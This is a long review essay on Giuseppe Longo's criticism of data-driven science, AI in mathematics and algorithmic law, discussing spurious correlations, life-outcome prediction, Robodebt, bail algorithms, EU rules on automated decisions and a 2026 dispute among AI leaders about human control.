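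Other institutions are moving in the same direction. In autumn 2026 CoARA France, the French chapter of an international coalition for reforming research assessment, listed 69 signatories, 57 of which were putting the agreement into practice. In June 2026 the US National Institutes of Health asked for proposals to reduce reliance on publication and citation counts. Cambridge University Press supported this review in *Supporting reform on research assessment* (2026). But in March Clarivate announced in *National Research Council of Italy Joins Early Adopter Cohort* (2026) that the council had joined the trial of an AI research-evaluation platform that draws on the Web of Science.

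### Solved problems as a measure of mathematics

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among them Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, made a parallel argument about the number of problems AI solves in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published on 11 September 2026. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. The medallists accept that AI can now solve important problems, but they object to AI companies using the number solved as a benchmark.

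The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) gives the fullest account of the medallists' reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They call problem solving a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy, because whoever solved it had usually found a new idea, which others then explained and simplified until students could learn it. If a company pursues solutions for their own sake, it can produce many true statements without this slower work. The medallists also worry about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems.

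By 18 September more than 7,000 people had signed, but *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could interpret an AI's proofs in the same way. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers did not sign either, and published his reasons.

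A correct proof is a much more reliable measure than a citation count, because it stays correct whatever the motive for producing it. The AI proofs are also hard to reconcile with Longo's claim, in his 2014 article, that every difficult problem needs a new theoretical framework. Either the proofs contain such frameworks, and machines have begun to build theories, or some difficult problems never needed one. The medallists avoid this difficulty because their argument allows for AI that has new ideas. They say mathematicians would still have to develop those ideas and connect them with the rest of mathematics.

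### The end of theory

Longo's second target is the use of data without a theory. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, argued in his essay *The End of Theory* that scientists with enough data no longer need models or causes, because "correlation is enough". He gave the example of Google, which could translate between languages without a theory of either. Anderson has since proved largely right about translation, as today's systems learn from vast collections of text with no hand-written grammar.

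Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, set out to prove Anderson wrong mathematically. Cristian Calude is a computer scientist at the University of Auckland. The two do not object to data analysis itself. They note that, long before anyone knew about microbes, Chinese doctors saw that a mild smallpox infection protects against a severe one. Other observers linked the direction of a comet's tail to the emperor's chances in battle. In Calude and Longo's view, theory is what distinguishes the useful correlation from the useless one. But they also report that the doctors confirmed the smallpox correlation by inoculating large numbers of people, centuries before there was a theory to explain it.

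Their main tool is a theorem that the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927. In the smallest case, someone colours each of the numbers 1 to 8 red or blue and tries to avoid three equally spaced numbers of the same colour. This is possible:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | B | B | R | R | B | B |

If we add a 9, then 1, 5 and 9 are all red if it is red, and 7, 8 and 9 are all blue if it is blue. You can prove with a short argument that no other colouring of the numbers 1 to 9 works either.

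- Suppose 4 and 6 have the same colour, say red. Then 2, 5 and 8 must all be blue, because each of them would complete a red trio with 4 and 6. But 2, 5 and 8 are equally spaced.
- Suppose instead that 4 is red and 6 is blue. The number 5 matches one of them, and by symmetry it is enough to try red. Then 3 must be blue (because of 4 and 5), 9 red (3 and 6), 1 blue (5 and 9), 7 blue (5 and 9), 8 red (6 and 7) and 2 red (1 and 3). Now 2, 5 and 8 are all red.

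Van der Waerden proved that the same thing happens for any number of colours and any length of pattern, provided the list is long enough. Calude and Longo treat the colours as entries in a database. In a long enough list, some value must return at regular intervals even if the values come from tossing a coin, so an analyst who sees such a pattern may mistake it for a law. Frank Ramsey proved a related theorem about relations. For example, among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers.

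The guarantee has little practical force because the required list size grows so fast. With two colours, a list must have 9 numbers to guarantee a pattern of three, 35 for a pattern of four, 178 for five and 1,132 for six. A result of Elwyn Berlekamp implies that guaranteeing a pattern of 32 takes more than 66 billion. But a random list of only a million reds and blues contains about seven equally spaced runs of 32 on average, because there are so many places to look. Elementary probability is therefore a better argument against careless data mining than van der Waerden's theorem.

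Calude and Longo also claim that most correlations in large databases are spurious, meaning that they arise by chance and give no information about the process behind the data. They show that almost all long strings of 0s and 1s are random, in the sense that no program can shorten them much. For a string of 2,048 digits, the probability that it can be shortened by 13.6 per cent is below 10⁻⁸². But they took the 13.6 per cent from a test of how much compression programs shorten real files. Real files are therefore very unlike typical strings, because people and natural processes put patterns into them. The proof is about all possible databases, so it doesn't show that most correlations in an actual hospital's records are spurious.

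### Testing on fresh data

Analysts also have a standard defence that needs no theory of the subject. They look for patterns in one part of the data and check them on another. Suppose someone tests 1,000 meaningless predictors, each with a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck. About 50 will pass. On fresh data, only two or three of those 50 will pass again, and a third round will probably remove those as well.

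Calude and Longo do not discuss this defence. Judging from Longo's other arguments, they would probably answer that fresh data help only if the process that produced them stays the same. If a society's space of possibilities changes, a pattern that passed every test last year can fail next year. Part of the 2016 article supports this answer. Even when its laws are fixed, a system with more variables takes longer to return to a past state. In a standard example, 100 balls start in one urn, and each second a randomly chosen ball switches to the other urn. All the balls will eventually return to the first urn, but on average this takes about three trillion times the age of the universe.

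Google Flu Trends is an example of the problem. Starting in 2008, Google estimated flu cases in the United States from people's searches, using terms it had chosen by comparing 50 million of them with past cases. The estimates did well on data that Google had not used to choose the terms. But David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Google had meanwhile changed its search engine, including the terms it suggested to users.

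Weather forecasting gives Anderson more support. Calude and Longo quote physicists who cite it as a case where prediction from past observations alone soon fails. But in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues trained a model on 39 years of past weather, and it beat the leading physics-based system on 90 per cent of their measures. This success still depended on theory, since meteorologists had used a physical model to fill gaps in the historical record. Longo would probably answer that prediction from past data can work when the underlying laws stay the same, as they do for the atmosphere.

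### Predicting lives

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well people's lives can be predicted. Sociologists had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth and collected 12,942 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave these data to 160 teams and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers showed the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept back others for the final test.

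On the organisers' scale, 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by a sociologist did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

This failure of prediction differs from the one in Calude and Longo's theorem. The final test exposed chance patterns, as it should, and little predictive information remained. To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Some important events happened after the researchers had collected their data, and the surveys had missed other important factors. Lundberg's team expects many life outcomes to stay hard to predict, even with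 large databases and complex algorithms.

Bigger databases help with some questions. Germans Savcisens and colleagues, in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), trained a model on Danish records of health, work and income covering about six million people. The model was better than life tables and other machine-learning methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. An insurer can use such forecasts because they need to be right only on average over thousands of customers, but a social worker deciding about one child needs the forecast to be right for that child. With the four-variable model, the family can at least see what the prediction is based on.

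## Algorithms, law and democracy, 2018–2026

In October 2016 the French parliament passed a law that opened court decisions to the public as data. Companies could then build software that compares a new dispute with past ones and predicts how a court will decide it. Antoine Garapon, a magistrate, and Jean Lassègue, a philosopher who had written with Longo on Alan Turing, responded in 2018 with *Justice digitale*, a book about how law changes when machines apply it.

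### Judges and digital rules

Garapon and Lassègue argue that a judge must sometimes suspend a rule, for example to protect a fundamental right. They therefore reject the view, held by many computer scientists, that judging is a computation with statutes and evidence as the input and the decision as the output. They think a law that determined every outcome in advance would be inhuman.

Benisty (2021), in *Varia autour de Justice digitale*, objects that they exaggerate the judge's freedom. In continental Europe judges mainly apply general rules made by others. If they may set a rule aside in the name of ever vaguer rights, a few people's whims can override political decisions. This is also a difficulty for Longo, who defends law as the outcome of public debate, because a judge who departs from a statute departs from that outcome. Benisty still wants human judges, and sees the germ of totalitarianism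 in a law that develops mechanically. He asks whether software could decide cases first and leave appeals to a human judge. Opponents of any such cooperation point to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and ignore correct information that contradicts it.

In *Le numérique contre le politique*, dedicated to Longo, Garapon and Lassègue (2021) argue that law depends on shared space. They distinguish geometrical space, defined by distances, from the places that people build and give meaning to together. They quote the sociologist Georg Simmel on the door, which closes off a home but which people can open at any time. A courtroom is such a place, because it separates a dispute from the street and lets both sides and the public watch the same hearing. A computer applies rules without any such place. The argument works better for trials than for law in general, since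 tax offices posted assessments long before they had computers.

Longo approached the subject from mathematics. *Selected publications by Giuseppe Longo, after 1990* lists a 2020 essay he wrote with Lassègue on what it means to write a law, published in a volume in Supiot's honour. In *Le cauchemar de Prométhée* ("Prometheus's nightmare"), Longo (2023) asks how far people may transform nature without knowing the consequences. Lassègue wrote the book's preface and Supiot the postface. Longo wants alternatives to governing people and nature by algorithms and supposedly objective optimisation methods.

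He points out that the logicians who defined the algorithm wanted to prove what algorithms cannot do. Turing's work, for example, implies that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, running for ever if predicted to stop and stopping if predicted to run for ever, so either prediction would be wrong. But judges can't answer this question for every program either, so the theorem is no reason to prefer judges to algorithms.

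### *L'empire numérique*

Lassègue and Longo published *L'empire numérique* ("The digital empire") in March 2025. Its main thesis is that the digital is a form of alphabetic writing. *L'alphabet de l'esprit*, an earlier draft of the introduction, credits Clarisse Herrenschmidt with the idea that the digital is the latest stage in 53 centuries of writing.

Longo summarises the argument in English in *The dialectic between nature and culture* (2026). Phoenician writing had only consonants, so readers had to work out each word from its context. In such a script *ktb* can stand for "book", "library" or "librarian". The Greeks added vowels, which let readers sound out a text before they understood it. Longo connects this with democracy, because any literate man could read the written law without a priest or scribe. Vowels also made it possible to read a whole page mechanically without understanding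 any of it.

Computers separate signs from meaning completely. Longo gives the rule aa → ab, which turns the string aacd into abcd. The machine finds aa, replaces it with ab, and stops because no aa is left. Programs are also strings of signs, so one program can rewrite another, as a compiler does when it translates a programmer's text for the machine. Once somebody has decided what counts as income, a welfare rule such as "stop payment if income exceeds 500" becomes a string too.

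Longo's claim that only the heirs of the Greek alphabet could have invented such a machine is doubtful. More than two thousand years ago in India, the grammarian Pāṇini described Sanskrit with rules that replace one sequence of sounds with another, and students learned them by heart. And the historian William Harris argued in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that most people in the ancient world, including most Athenians, could not read.

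A law written with vowels could still be unclear. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, Solon's laws were so unclear that the popular courts had to decide a great many disputes, and some people thought he had made them unclear on purpose to give the people power. This story supports Longo's politics better than the alphabet does, because in it ordinary citizens interpret the law together.

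In the book's sixth chapter, Lassègue and Longo discuss what they call the antidemocratic tendencies of digitisation. They start with mechanised law, ask whether the nation is being "privatised", and describe the loss of a life lived in shared space and time. Garapon and Lassègue had already applied the argument to online platforms, whose owners govern users' dealings through hidden rules that keep changing. A ride-hailing company, for instance, can write the formula for drivers' pay, apply it, judge complaints about it and change it overnight, powers that a constitutional state would divide among different institutions.

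In the last chapter, Lassègue and Longo propose collaborative games, digital commons where people can work and keep a shared memory, fairer access to resources, and a "respatialisation" of law. Wikipedia is one example of what a commons can achieve, since its editors argue over their own rules on public pages. But someone with a wrong tax bill also needs a hearing, so the proposal about law matters most for Longo's argument.

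Lassègue and Longo do not oppose digital tools as such. They wrote the book partly at a distance, on a shared server, and they praise the use of computers in medical diagnosis and climate forecasting. They also admit that they have always worked in rich countries and that few people in the world enjoy the rule of law. Where courts are corrupt or lack resources, people may welcome digital tools for settling disputes, and Lassègue and Longo think others should listen to this demand for emancipation. This concession is important because someone whose local judge takes bribes will compare an algorithm with that judge, and may reasonably choose the algorithm.

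### Language models as optimisation

Longo applies this criticism to neural networks too, even though nobody writes their rules in advance. During training, a computer adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples or earn a high score. He argues that this is still optimisation, using methods from physics, and that it does not give the signs meaning.

Longo applies the argument to large language models in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, his chapter in the collection *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*. He treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. After "Marie's favourite dish is", the word "pizza" is more probable than "wood". A program that always chose the most probable word would always give the same answer, so developers add randomness.

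If the model gives pizza a probability of 50 per cent, rice 30, soup 15 and wood 5, "top-k" sampling with k = 2 draws at random between pizza and rice. "Top-p" sampling with a threshold of 90 per cent keeps the most probable words until their combined probability reaches the threshold, so soup is also possible.

Longo compares the output of language models to clouds. Nobody can predict a cloud's shape, and people may see an elephant in it, but the cloud has not created anything. He contrasts this with a jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard in front of an audience, taking a risk that shapes what she invents. He expects language models to produce a mechanised "common sense" that stays close to the average.

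Some evidence supports this. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. However, Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), found the opposite effect in Go. They analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed human players, professionals made better moves and more new ones.

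The political part of Longo's chapter is more speculative. He fears that people will see no reason to study if machines can answer every question, and that this helps leaders who shout slogans instead of reasoning. He gives no data on whether people who use AI are more likely to support such leaders. He also says that talk of replacing workers lets employers lower wages, whereas machines that assist workers can raise their skills and pay.

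Longo has two other recent publications on AI. The title of *The Evil of Banality* (2025), a paper for a Cornell series on AI and the humanities, reverses Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil". *The Organism Is a Theory* (Longo and Nocek, 2025) reprints essays from 2013 to 2021 and adds a conversation between Longo and Nocek, a philosopher of technology, from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *New Book* (SLSA, 2026), a notice from a society for literature, science and the arts, presents the volume mainly as a critique of computational models of living things.

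### Mathematics and driverless cars

In the chapter on language models, Longo says that they cannot produce proofs by contradiction, in which a mathematician assumes the opposite of a claim and derives an impossibility. He cites a 2023 paper in which Oldenburg says that such proofs need longer chains of connections than the models can handle. This is wrong, because language models now write such proofs routinely and have solved far harder problems.

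In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both are sums of n! (1 × 2 × … × n) products, but a well-known short cut gives the determinant in about n³ steps. The theorem rules out any comparable short cut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of n. These AI-written proofs are of a kind Longo has always admired, since they show what calculation cannot do.

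In the 2016 interview and its revisions up to 2020, Longo also described automation as slow and had doubts about driverless cars. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, gave about 14 million rides in 2025. Its researchers Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, and found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

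Longo was therefore wrong about what machines would be able to do. These results do not settle his question about who may decide, because being good at a task gives neither a person nor a machine a special right to set the rules for it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of Longo's claim about law because officials turned a statute into a calculation. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency compared people's benefit claims with annual income figures from the tax office. By law, a person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the agency divided her annual income by 26 and used the average for every fortnight.

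In an invented example of the error, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job, earns nothing for the other half and correctly claims benefits. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. At 2017 rates, that income would have cut a single person's unemployment payment of about A$530 almost to zero. Averaging therefore turns her thirteen correct payments into a false debt of about A$6,800, and she has to find old payslips to disprove it.

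Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no legal basis. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the method several times, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using it. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful, after the government conceded the point. In 2021 the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

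Robodebt supports Longo in one respect, since the calculation left out each person's circumstances and courts had to restore them. But the correct rule was also arithmetical, and a program given fortnightly payslips could have applied it. The officials' mistake was to program a different rule from the one parliament had adopted, and then to ignore the people who pointed this out. The law corrected the mistake, but this took more than four years.

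### How consistent are human judges?

The case for algorithms rests partly on how badly people decide. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied more than 750,000 arrests in New York City, where state law required judges to base pretrial release only on the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the researchers' model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers estimated that following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 per cent without increasing missed dates.

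Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases, so their results are a simulation. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), analysed an experiment in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and decisions based on the score alone were worse than the judge's. However, the score used only nine factors and was much simpler than Kleinberg's model.

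Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Researchers in France would have trouble finding out which judges belong to each group, because since 2019 anyone who uses judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions has risked up to five years in prison.

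These studies are about prediction, but language models can also apply legal rules. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for the judges. If a judge's job is mainly to apply general rules, as Benisty thinks, this result counts strongly in the model's favour. Garapon and Lassègue would ask whether the model can also recognise when to suspend a rule.

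Somebody must decide how much risk justifies jail, however good the prediction is. New York's legislature made part of this decision in 2019, when it abolished cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, decisions to which the person explicitly consents, and decisions authorised by a law that provides safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

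The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that a company must explain intelligibly how it used a person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive, under which only a human may suspend or dismiss someone who works through an online platform.

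The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide on welfare benefits, credit or jobs, or help judges interpret the law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee and override them. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

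In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that the administration may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without official control and approval. This stricter limit comes close to Longo's worry about writing that rewrites itself.

All these rules depend on the people who oversee the machine. An official with two minutes for each file will probably approve whatever it proposes, and the bail studies suggest that many officials who override it will make things worse. A right to contest the decision before an independent court is a stronger protection, because the affected person has a reason to look for mistakes.

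### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have since disagreed about who may decide. Axios reported in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge.

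Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Newsweek ("Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI", November 2026) that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Longo could accept Amodei's distinction, but it is hard to apply in a government office. Dividing someone's annual income by 26 is a task, yet Australian officials used the result to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people.
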